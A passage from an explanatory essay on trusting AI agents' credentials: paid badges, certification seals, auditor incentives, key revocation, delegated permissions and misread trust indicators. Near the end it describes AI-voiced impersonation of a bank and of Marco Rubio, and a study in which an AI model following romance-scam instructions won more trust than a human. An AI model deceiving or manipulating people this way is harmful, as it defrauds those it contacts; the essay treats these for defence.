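| Chance that a badged account is genuine, if half of all such accounts are | 98% | 67% | 33% |
| The same, if one in ten is | 87% | 18% | 5% |

The ratio falls from 60 to 2 mainly because impostors can now get the badge, and only partly because some genuine accounts refuse to pay. In the last column the badge is a warning sign, and a reader would do better to avoid accounts that have it.

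A missing badge is also weaker evidence of an impostor than before. In the first set of figures, 40% of genuine accounts and 99% of impostors have no badge, so an account without one deserves suspicion. Once anyone can buy a badge, the shares are 60% and 80%.

### When the fee is worth paying

An impostor will buy the badge if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

s × G > f + c

Here s is the chance that the badge lasts long enough to be useful, G is the extra money it brings in, f is the fee, and c covers other costs, such as a phone number and an old account. If the fee is $8, the other costs are $12 and the badge brings in an extra $500 from a scam, buying the badge is worthwhile whenever s exceeds 4%. The scam would therefore still be profitable on average if X caught 19 out of 20 such impostors.

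The same holds for agents. A fraudster who spends 2,000 dollars on a shell company and credentials to steal 12,000 dollars' worth of hotel rooms needs a success rate of only 17% to break even. An issuer could stop this fraud by charging more than 12,000 dollars, but hardly any honest start-up would apply at that price. A fee selects for applicants who value the credential highly, and these often include fraudsters.

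Fees work better against fraud that needs many accounts. A genuine user pays 8 dollars a month, while a spammer who runs 1,000 accounts and loses every badge within a day has to spend 8,000 dollars a day to replace them. An expert interviewed by the European Commission agreed that charging could deter some spam, but pointed out that 8 dollars is trivial to a government running a manipulation campaign.

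### Websites with the TRUSTe seal

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found a situation on the web similar to the one in the last column of the badge table. TRUSTe was the best-known company that certified websites' privacy practices. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year and displayed its seal on their registration and checkout pages.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor across about half a million of the most popular websites, according to a large American internet provider. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to every web form it found and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. A site that did badly on such tests counted as untrustworthy.

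| | Sites in the sample | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so the ratio in the badge formula is about 0.45. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for sites' popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

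Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*. A dubious site gains more from looking safe than a famous one does, so dubious sites will be especially eager to apply if the check is easy to pass. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and it had found that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

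Some visitors kept trusting the seal, and sites kept paying for it, even though it was poor evidence. Edelman suggests that this is because some people learn slowly, so an issuer's reliable early members make the seal valuable to the worse ones who join later. His historical figures fit this. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, he rated the early members on their later behaviour, since nobody had tested them in 1998.

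TRUSTe's rival, the Better Business Bureau (BBB), also charged the sites it certified, from $225 to $5,000 a year according to Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*. But it required applicants to belong to a local BBB chapter and examined them in more detail. Its results look much better, though they rest on three bad sites, and four more would have brought it level with the average. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's table shows a negative but statistically insignificant estimate for the BBB seal, which doesn't support his statement that the good result holds there too. The evidence against TRUSTe is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the BBB.

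TRUSTe disputed an earlier draft of the study. It said that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, that a third had been listed by mistake, and that an accreditation programme would tend to err towards rating companies as trustworthy. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's objection about privacy is fair, because a site could send 485 emails a week, as one member did, without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman measured whether the seal helped visitors avoid bad sites, not whether TRUSTe applied its own standards.

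In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, despite telling the public that it re-examined every certified company each year. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe settled and agreed to pay 200,000 dollars. That was less than 200 dollars for each missed review, far below its highest annual fee. A penalty this small would do little to persuade an issuer to pay for careful work, though the settlement also imposed record-keeping duties and damaged TRUSTe's reputation.

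### Auditors of factories in Gujarat

The X and TRUSTe cases don't show what would have happened under a different arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested one in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Auditors could already lose their licence for dishonesty, and could serve the same factory only for a limited time. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the reports were unreliable.

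The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Usual price of an audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
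| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Independent engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. At the end of the experiment, the colleges visited factories that were still under the old rules, without telling the auditors beforehand, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

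False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, which is strong evidence that the incentives caused the difference rather than the recruitment of more honest people. The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

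Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. If nobody re-checks, a factory can bribe an auditor it didn't choose. And if the price doesn't cover the cost of taking samples, auditors will be tempted to invent results. Their argument is plausible, but an issuer that copied only one part of the reform could not expect an 80% improvement.

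### Arrangements that reduce the pressure

The simplest change is to charge for the examination instead of the approval, so that a refused applicant pays the same as an accepted one. This removes the immediate reward for approving an applicant. But issuers may still hope for renewals, and applicants can still look for a lenient issuer. To prevent that, someone other than the applicant has to choose the checker, as in Gujarat.

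Random re-checks and liability work together. Suppose an issuer gains F by approving a bad applicant, an outsider re-checks a share r of approvals, and the issuer pays L for every bad approval that the re-check finds. Approving the applicant loses money if

r × L > F

If an issuer gains 1,000 dollars from a faulty approval and one approval in five is re-checked, the penalty has to exceed 5,000 dollars. If only one in fifty is re-checked, it has to exceed 50,000. These figures assume that a re-check always finds the fault, so in practice the penalty should be higher. Frequent re-checks are fairer to small issuers, which might not survive a very large penalty.

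Edelman proposes making certifiers liable if they fail to take reasonable care, and notes that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. An issuer that disclaims its own statements gives the hotel little reason to believe them. But liability can make issuers too cautious. If an issuer pays 5,000 dollars for a bad approval and nothing for a wrongful refusal, it may reject anyone unusual, including the traveller who runs an agent on a laptop. A cap on each payment and a right to have another examiner review a refusal would help.

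Payment and checking should also have separate marks. X's mistake would have been much less serious if its subscribers had received a new symbol and the blue check had stayed with accounts whose identity somebody had confirmed. For an operator's credential, the distinction could look like this:

```
control of domain:     checked 1 December 2026
company registration:  checked 1 December 2026
beneficial owner:      not checked
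priority listing:      paid
```

The hotel's software can then ignore the last line when it decides whether to accept a booking.

### What fees pay for

Defenders of fees can reply that somebody has to pay for checking. Twitter's free check reached few people, and Twitter couldn't keep up when it opened the check to everyone. The BBB's careful privacy programme had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed to new applicants. Its less demanding reliability seal had about fifty thousand members, who were somewhat less trustworthy. Free or very cheap checks can leave most honest applicants with no way to prove themselves.

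The Gujarat experiment supports part of this argument. The honest audits cost nearly twice as much as the usual ones, whose price was often too low to cover the necessary measurements. A very low price may therefore be a sign that the checks aren't being done.

A fee widens access to a meaningful mark only if enough of it funds the check. At an illustrative wage of 30 dollars an hour, X's average review of about 66 seconds would have cost 55 cents, or 7% of the first month's subscription. Meta Verified also charges a fee and accepts people who aren't famous, but it asks for an ID. X could therefore have ended the "lords & peasants" system without giving up identity checks. The case for fees justifies charging for an examination, but not letting the applicant pay for the result.

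### Certifiers that earn from agents' traffic

Several companies that vouch for agents profit from approving busy operators, even if they issue the credentials free of charge. Visa approves agents and earns money when people pay with its cards. GoDaddy runs a registry of agents and sells domain names to their operators. An AI company that vouches for agents on its platform earns more when its customers' agents do more work.

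Suppose a certifier charges an operator 1,000 dollars and also takes 0.5% of the 2 million dollars that the operator's agents spend each year. An approval is worth 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 dollars to the certifier in the first year. Charging refused applicants the same fee removes only 1,000 dollars of the incentive to approve. If one approval in five is re-checked, the certifier's payment for a bad approval has to exceed 55,000 dollars to outweigh the gain, eleven times as much as for a certifier that earns only the fee. The pressure to approve is greatest for the largest operators, whose mistakes would affect the most hotels.

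These companies have reasons to be careful. If approved agents often turned out to be fraudulent, merchants might stop accepting them, and Visa has a valuable reputation to protect. But merchants often bear the loss when somebody pays online with a stolen card, so fraud may not hurt a payment network until later. Websites pay Cloudflare to filter their traffic, which should make it stricter than a company paid by operators. It may even be too strict, since it also benefits when sites feel they need protection from unsigned agents.

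Browser makers, which had no stake in the fees, provided the outside check on Symantec and Entrust. Agent certifiers need one too. It could work roughly like this:

1. Every certifier pays into a common pool in proportion to the number of operators it approves.
2. An independent body uses the pool to hire examiners who earn nothing from agents' traffic.
3. The body chooses one approval in five at random and assigns an examiner to repeat the check.
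4. It publishes each certifier's error rate, and the certifier pays a fixed amount for every bad approval.

The body could also send certifiers false applications, as Findley and colleagues did with their invented consultants. One application might pair a real travel firm's registration number with somebody else's key, and a careful certifier should refuse it. These tests would measure how often certifiers approve impostors, which is the mistake that matters most to the hotel, and they would cost much less than re-examining a large operator.

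No such body exists for agents yet. Until one does, a hotel can ask a certifier how many applicants it has refused, what it earns from the ones it approves, and who re-checks its work. Visa disclosed little about its vetting at launch, so a hotel could reasonably treat a Visa listing as one piece of evidence among several and still ask for prepayment before it holds forty rooms.

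## Withdrawing trust after a theft or a failure

Even if an issuer checks an operator carefully, a thief can later copy the operator's private key. The credential will still verify, because nothing in it has changed. Revocation means declaring a credential invalid before it expires, and it protects a hotel only once the hotel's software receives notice of it.

### Five things that may need cancelling

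| What has failed | Example | Who can act | What should keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permission | The traveller no longer wants the room | The traveller | The agent's work for other customers |
| One agent's key | A thief copies booker.example's private key | The operator | The operator's name and record |
| An operator | Booker Travel turns out to be a fraud | Hotels, and issuers that vouched for it | Other operators with the same issuer |
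| An issuer | An authority signs for impostors | Whoever keeps the list of accepted issuers | Credentials from other issuers |
| A signature algorithm | Somebody learns to forge signatures | Everyone who signs or checks | Keys that use other algorithms |

No single mechanism covers all five. An honest operator wants a stolen key to stop working, so hotels can leave the removal to the operator. But a fraudulent operator will keep its keys published, so others have to act without its consent. Cancelling too much also does damage. If the traveller could stop one booking only by cancelling the operator's key, every other customer's agent would stop working too.

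A broken signature algorithm is the hardest case. An attacker can forge signed revocation notices, and a replacement key of the same type is as weak as the old one.

### How browsers check for revoked certificates

Certificate authorities first announced revocations in a *certificate revocation list* (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. A browser had to download the whole file to check one site. After the Heartbleed bug exposed private keys on many servers in April 2014, Cloudflare revoked its customers' certificates in bulk, and one authority's list grew from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes.

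The *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP) replaced the download with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the serial number to the authority's server, which returns a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. This slowed page loads, and the servers sometimes failed, so most browsers loaded the page anyway if no answer came.

That made the check nearly useless against a serious attacker, because somebody who can divert the traveller's connection to a false site can usually block the OCSP query too. Adam Langley of Google compared such checks in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps when you crash, and Chrome stopped making them routinely that year. Browsers could have refused to load any page without an answer, but then a failure at one authority's status server would have made all its customers' sites unreachable.

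OCSP also revealed to the authority which internet address was visiting which site. Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason for shutting down its OCSP service, which handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak, in August 2025. A site can avoid the privacy problem by sending a recent signed answer with its certificate, but browsers rarely required one, so an attacker could leave it out.

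Firefox now keeps a compressed list on the user's device. The method comes from *CRLite* (2017) by Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, whose original version works like this:

1. The builder packs all revoked certificates into a *filter*, a compact table that flags every revoked certificate but also a few valid ones.
2. The builder tests every valid certificate in the public logs against the filter and finds the ones it wrongly flags.
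3. A second filter holds those exceptions. It wrongly catches a few revoked certificates, which go into a third filter, and so on until no mistakes remain.

Firefox uses a more compact variant and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day. The check happens on the device, so it doesn't reveal which site the user visited, and there is no query for an attacker to block. The method needs a complete list of valid certificates, which only the public logs made available. A registry of agents could offer hotels a similar check, but only if the credentials it covers are in a public log.

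### Shorter certificate lifetimes

The other response was to make certificates expire sooner. Apple proposed the current schedule, and the CA/Browser Forum adopted it in April 2025 with no votes against.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | How long an authority may reuse a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
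| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Apple argued that the facts in a certificate go out of date and that revocation did not reliably fix this. In *Stale TLS Certificates* (2023), Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues had measured how often someone other than a domain's current owner held a key with a valid certificate for it. This happens when a thief takes the key, the domain changes hands, or a site leaves a hosting company that managed its certificate. They found more than 15,000 newly affected domains a day and estimated that a 90-day limit on certificate lifetimes would cut this unwanted access by 75%.

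If Booker Travel had bought booker.example from a previous owner, that owner might still hold a valid certificate for it. A previous owner who could also divert the hotel's connection could supply a false key directory.

Shorter lifetimes help less against a thief who acts quickly. The forged Google certificate in the DigiNotar attack dated from 10 July 2011, so under a 47-day limit it would have expired on 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it. Under a six-day limit, all the known forgeries would have expired before the mass interception began on 4 August, since the last of them dated from 20 July.

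Let's Encrypt has offered six-day certificates to everyone since January 2026, and industry rules don't require authorities to revoke certificates that short-lived. But a site that uses them has to renew them every few days, and it goes offline if renewal fails for a week.

### Key removal in Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth has neither revocation lists nor status queries. An operator whose key has leaked deletes it from the directory at booker.example and publishes a new one. The operator's web address stays the same, so hotels that know booker.example can still recognize it. But Meunier and Major write that removing a key does not revoke it. Hotels keep copies of the directory, and the protocol gives the operator no way to tell them that it has changed. The stolen key works at each hotel until that hotel's copy expires and the hotel fetches a new one. In the draft's example directory, a copy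 lasts 24 hours.

The hotel keeps its stored keys when the directory doesn't respond, because a failed request doesn't count as a removal. Otherwise, an attacker could shut out a real operator without stealing anything, by flooding booker.example with traffic until every hotel dropped the operator's keys.

This rule has the same weakness as the browsers' practice of continuing. A thief who has the key can flood the directory with requests so that hotels never see that the key has been removed. The draft's example key expires 30 days after its start date, and a hotel that enforces such dates limits how long this attack can work. The hotel can also keep the old key but be more cautious while the directory is unreachable, for example by still showing room prices but asking for prepayment before it accepts a booking.

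### Thirty hours with a stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the operator's private key, and the operator notices after 6 hours and removes the key at once. Hotels cache the directory for 24 hours, and the agent's signatures are valid for 1 hour.

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The thief copies the key |
| Just before 6 | A hotel fetches the directory, which still contains the key |
| 6 | The operator notices the theft and removes the key |
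| Just before 30 | The hotel's copy expires, and its next fetch shows that the key is gone |

worst case = time to detect + cache time = 6 + 24 = 30 hours

If hotels refresh their copies at random times, the average is 6 + 12 = 18 hours.

The hotel needs the public key to verify any signature, so the thief's last signature stops working when the hotel drops the key, even if it has 50 minutes left. The signature's one-hour lifetime adds to the 30-hour worst case only if the hotel checks a signature once and then opens a login session. If that session ends when the signature expires, the worst case is 31 hours. If it lasts 12 hours, the thief has almost 42 hours.

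| Change | Worst case without a session |
|---|---|
| None | 6 + 24 = 30 hours |
| Signatures valid for 5 minutes | 6 + 24 = 30 hours |
| Detection after 1 hour | 1 + 24 = 25 hours |
| Directory cached for 1 hour | 6 + 1 = 7 hours |
| Detection after 1 hour and a 1-hour cache | 1 + 1 = 2 hours |

Shortening the cache lifetime helps most by far. Meunier and Major call signature lifetimes the only measure that takes effect before a hotel next refreshes its cache. That is true when a thief has copied a signed request, because the copy expires within the hour even if nobody notices the theft. But a thief with the private key can sign a new request every minute, so the lifetime the honest agent chose makes no difference.

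A one-hour cache puts little load on the operator's server. If 10,000 hotels each fetched the directory 24 times a day, the server would answer fewer than three requests a second. A hotel can also fetch a fresh copy just before an expensive booking, which reduces the exposure for that booking to the 6 hours before detection. Hotels that get their keys from a republished list have less control, because a weekly list can add a week to the delay.

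### Withdrawing a permission that agents have passed on

A traveller who cancels a trip needs to revoke the agent's permission but not its key. This gets difficult once agent A has passed the permission to agent B and B has passed it to C. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent may carry on after the agent above it has changed its plan, and that a queued action can still be pending after its approval has ended. If C queues a payment at 21:50 and the traveller cancels at 22:00, a permission check made at 21:50 won't stop the payment from going out at 23:00.

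The simplest remedy is short expiry. If every link in the chain lasts 15 minutes, A can cut off B by not renewing, and B and every agent below it lose the permission within 15 minutes without anyone having to send a message. But A must stay online for as long as the job lasts, and a brief failure at A stops legitimate work by the agents below it.

The hotel or wallet can instead check the permission's status when the action takes effect. For payments, the wallet is the natural place to check. If every payment under the traveller's mandate needs a token from one wallet, cancelling the mandate there stops all the agents from paying, however many times they have passed it on. Permissions to read files or submit forms often have no single place where every use can be checked.

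Cancelling only one branch is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose A plans the trip and B handles changes to it. Both may ask C to pay for the hotel room, and C passes part of the work to D, which another company runs:

```
traveller -> A -> C -> D
traveller -> B -> C
```

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for working out who should lose the permission when somebody withdraws one of these arrows:

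lost = agents reachable before − agents reachable after

An agent is reachable if an unbroken chain of valid permissions connects it to the traveller. The rule gives these results:

| Withdrawn | Who should lose the permission | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | Nobody, because C still has B's permission | Stopping C and everything below it |
| A → C, if B never authorized C | C and D | Stopping C but missing D at the other company |
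| A → C and B → C together | C and D | Handling each alone and finding nobody to stop |

The last mistake, adding up the separate answers for each arrow, is easy to make in code because each answer is correct by itself. Liu and colleagues tested this method on nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

They also ran workflows in LangGraph, a common tool for building agents, and replayed 1,960 single withdrawals. Stopping everything below the withdrawn arrow was right in only 36% of them. Stopping only the agents that one company could see was right in 49%, and it failed in all 880 cases where the effect crossed into another company. The researchers designed these workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often real systems would fail. But the mistakes come from the shape of the graph, and they can happen in any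 system with shared agents.

VERA lets a hotel check the result from signed records without contacting a central server. Each company signs a list of the permissions its agents have accepted, so nobody can hide a surviving path. The method assumes that one valid path is enough, so the traveller would need a different rule if A and B both had to approve a payment. VERA also shows who still has a permission, but not how much money is left under it.

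Liu and colleagues leave open how the news of a withdrawal reaches everyone. They give a simple estimate of the damage in the meantime:

actions after withdrawal = rate × (cache time + delivery delay)

If an agent makes 10 payments an hour, a 1-hour cache and a half-hour delay could let it make 10 × 1.5 = 15 payments after the traveller has withdrawn permission. For most travellers, short expiry and one check at the wallet would be enough. The full graph is more useful to companies whose agents share helpers and run for weeks.

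### Speed against outages and tracking

Faster revocation usually means depending more on a server that can fail. In November 2020, Apple's server for checking developers' certificates slowed down, and applications on Macs around the world took minutes to open or hung. The Macs were built to open applications anyway if they couldn't reach the server, but not if it answered slowly. An agent system that checks every permission online should therefore set a time limit for each check and decide in advance what happens if a check exceeds it.

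Revocation can also cause an outage when it works. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found that a bug had made it skip some checks of CAA records, affecting about 3 million certificates. The rules required it to revoke them within five days. It revoked about 1.7 million by the deadline but left more than a million in place, because the sites using them had not replaced them and visitors would have seen warnings. This was a reasonable choice because the bug had probably helped few impostors, if any, but it would have been a bad choice if the certificates' keys had been stolen.

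The risk of tracking depends on who answers the hotel's query. The operator learns little when the hotel fetches booker.example's directory, because its own agent has just contacted the hotel. But a bank or wallet that answers queries about the traveller's mandate can build a record of where the traveller goes. The World Wide Web Consortium's Bitstring Status List reduces this tracking. The issuer publishes one file with a single bit for each of at least 131,072 credentials, and the hotel downloads the whole file and looks up the traveller's bit. The issuer can see that a hotel downloaded the file, but not which credential it was checking. The hotel's copy is always a little old, so it learns of a withdrawn mandate with a short delay.

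A hotel needs more recent information about an agent for riskier requests. A key fetched a day ago is good enough for showing room prices. An ordinary booking could use a key fetched an hour ago and a recent status file. Before holding forty rooms, the hotel should fetch both again, and wait if it can't get an answer.

### Replacing a weakened algorithm

An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can *factor* that product, or find the two primes, can work out the private key. The record for factoring a standard test number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 it rose twice in 16 days, first to 862 bits and then to 896. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher set the later record using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make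 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind announced in November that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made it cheaper to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures for them.

These results affect 1024-bit keys, which survive mainly in old equipment and private systems. Website certificates have had to use at least 2048 bits since 2014. By NIST's usual estimates, breaking a 2048-bit key takes about 2^112 steps, roughly four billion times the 2^80 needed for a 1024-bit key. Neither result makes 2048-bit keys practical to break. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes a forgery method that somewhat lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses. A hotel should reject any agent key under 2048 bits, but the factoring records are no reason to reject RSA keys of 2048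 bits or more.

The RSA results also don't bear directly on Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme used in many of the Web Bot Auth draft's examples and in VERA's prototype, but a separate warning may. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from a list published by the US National Security Agency that 256-bit elliptic curves, including Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured other choices. The public evidence can't settle this, but Valsorda and Hurst both recommend moving to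 ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026) remains confident in its quantum-resistant standards and wants organisations to switch to them faster.

An operator can switch algorithms much as it replaces a key. It publishes an ML-DSA key beside the old key, signs with the new one, and later removes the old one. Hotels need software that can check the new signatures, and ML-DSA must be listed in a public register because the draft only permits algorithms listed there. ML-DSA signatures are at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, which could cause problems on servers with tight header limits.

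The change protects a hotel only once the hotel stops accepting the old algorithm. Hurst explains that if attackers can forge certificates under a certificate authority's old root, software that still trusts that root is exposed even after adding the replacement. Similarly, a hotel that accepts both Ed25519 and ML-DSA from booker.example is only as safe as the weaker of the two. But if it drops Ed25519 too early, it turns away every operator that hasn't switched. Hotels and operators therefore need a common cutoff date, and a way to bring it forward if somebody publishes a practical attack.

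If Ed25519 is broken next year, a traveller could deny having signed a mandate this year, and the hotel could no longer prove otherwise from the signature alone. If the hotel had already recorded the signed mandate's digest in a public append-only log, it could show that the signature existed before anyone could forge it.

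## Showing the result to people and to other agents

A correct check can still mislead whoever reads its result. Suppose the hotel's software checks Booker Travel's signature, mandate and company record and finds everything in order, so the clerk's screen shows "verified agent" in green. The clerk may think this means the guest will pay, which nobody has checked. Another agent that reads the same label may send Booker Travel a guest's passport scan. Browser makers have struggled with this problem for about 20 years.

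### A company's name in the address bar

Before issuing an *extended-validation* (EV) certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain and spends days or weeks confirming that it is a particular legal entity. Browsers used to display the result. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green, and Chrome and Firefox put the company's name and country beside the web address. An impostor could copy PayPal's page but supposedly couldn't get an EV certificate for PayPal, Inc., so visitors would notice that the name was missing.

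In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll got an Extended Validation (EV) certificate in a famous company's name without forging anything. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, while the payment company of that name is registered in Delaware. Willison's blog entry *12th December 2017* (2017) puts the cost at $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate. Carroll spent less than an hour on it, according to bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). Safari at that time hid the web address of an EV site and displayed only the company name, so Carroll's visitors saw only "Stripe, Inc" in the address bar.

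Comodo, which issued the certificate, revoked it at least four months later. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018) defends the revocation by citing a rule against misleading certificates, since Carroll had said he chose the name for its potential to confuse. Another authority also issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company, and Ryan Sleevi replied to a complaint on Mozilla's mailing list that this certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines (mozilla-dev-security-policy (2018)). Both certificates were accurate, but a company name is unique only within one register. To identify a company, people also need its place of registration, which the browsers showed in small print or not at all.

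### Whether people notice the name

*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested the green bar on 27 people. One group read Internet Explorer's help page about it, another saw the bar without an explanation, and a control group never saw it. Everyone first logged in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then judged whether 12 pages were real or fake. Some fakes used look-alike addresses such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others drew a complete fake browser window, including the green bar, inside the real one.

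| Fake page | How often participants called it real |
|---|---|
| False browser window | 63% |
| Look-alike address, no warning | 48% |
| Look-alike address, yellow warning | 11% |
| Numerical address that the browser blocked | 0% |

The green bar didn't help people who saw it without an explanation. They did about as well as the control group, and none of them mentioned using its colour. Those who had read the help page were more likely to accept both real and fake pages. Several had read that the browser warned about fraudulent sites, and concluded that a page without a warning must be fine. The groups were tiny. However, the participants knew they were looking for fakes, so people browsing normally would probably have done worse.

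*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes a far larger test at Google. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of its users and kept showing it to another 1%. Each group had millions of people. If people relied on the name, those who no longer saw it should have become more cautious.

| On pages with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
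|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted an offer to fill in a saved card | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Opened the panel with details about the site | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last row shows a clear difference, and many of those clicks may have been accidents, since the name made a large target. Of 20 popular sites examined individually, one lost some visits when its name disappeared. The experiment removed the name from genuine sites, so it doesn't show whether a missing name would alert someone who already found a web address odd.

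In a companion survey covering cases like Carroll's, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC, in some versions with the company registered in Mexico, Russia or Brazil. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group noticed something strange about the country. The wrong countries didn't significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." People were more likely to mention the padlock or the familiar design of the page, which a scammer can copy.

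### Why browsers took the marks away

Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved it into a menu in autumn 2019.

The padlock lasted longer. It means that the connection is encrypted and the certificate matches the domain, but many people read it as a sign that the site is honest. Fraudulent sites can use encryption too, and the FBI warned in 2019 against trusting a website just because it had a padlock. Google reported that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood precisely what the padlock meant, and in September 2023 Chrome replaced it with a neutral settings icon. Thompson and colleagues had compared such marks to an "engine OK" light in a car. Few drivers would notice if that light went out, though they do notice when a warning light comes on.

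In a discussion on mozilla-dev-security-policy (October 2019), one participant dismissed the Jackson study as 13 years old and far too small, and cited his own research with 85,000 users. The complaint about size is fair, but it doesn't apply to Chrome's experiment. *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (Saltaformaggio and Konte, 2019), a study that the certificate seller Sectigo publishes on its site, cites earlier work that found no link between EV domains and phishing. Even if that is right, it doesn't help a visitor who overlooks the missing name on a fake site. It might help software, which could check for an EV certificate every time.

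### An agent that says it works for the bank

Suppose the traveller gets a call from someone or something claiming to be the bank's AI assistant, in an artificial voice. The caller has the traveller's name and the last four digits of the card, and asks about a 390-dollar hotel charge. A bank might use such an agent, so the traveller can't assume that an artificial voice means fraud.

| What the caller offers | What an impostor needs |
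|---|---|
| The bank's number on the screen | A way to spoof it |
| The traveller's name and card digits | Leaked customer data |
| A familiar voice | A recording to clone |
| A logo or "verified" mark in a message | A copy of the image |
| A case that the bank can find when the traveller calls the number on the card | Control of the bank's phone line or its records |

The caller supplies everything in the first four rows, much as the attacker in Jackson's study drew the whole browser window. The phone companies' grades offer little protection either, since spoofed calls often carry good ones. Calling back lets the traveller, rather than the caller, choose the channel. A signature could in principle be just as strong, but a person can't verify one by ear, and a statement in the message that its signature is valid is only another unverified claim.

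Recent cases show how well the weaker evidence works for impostors. In June 2025, according to a State Department cable, somebody used an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to contact at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers. The account's display name was "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which looks like an official address, but anybody could have typed it. In November 2025 the FBI reported more than 5,100 complaints since January about criminals who took over accounts by posing as financial institutions, with losses above $262 million. People probably ran most of these schemes, using AI for a voice at most, but an agent could make far more of these calls.

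A warm manner is no evidence either. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people exchanged messages for seven days with a human and with an AI model that followed the same instructions, and they rated the model significantly higher on trust. The study concerned romance scams, so the effect may be smaller in a short call about a hotel bill.

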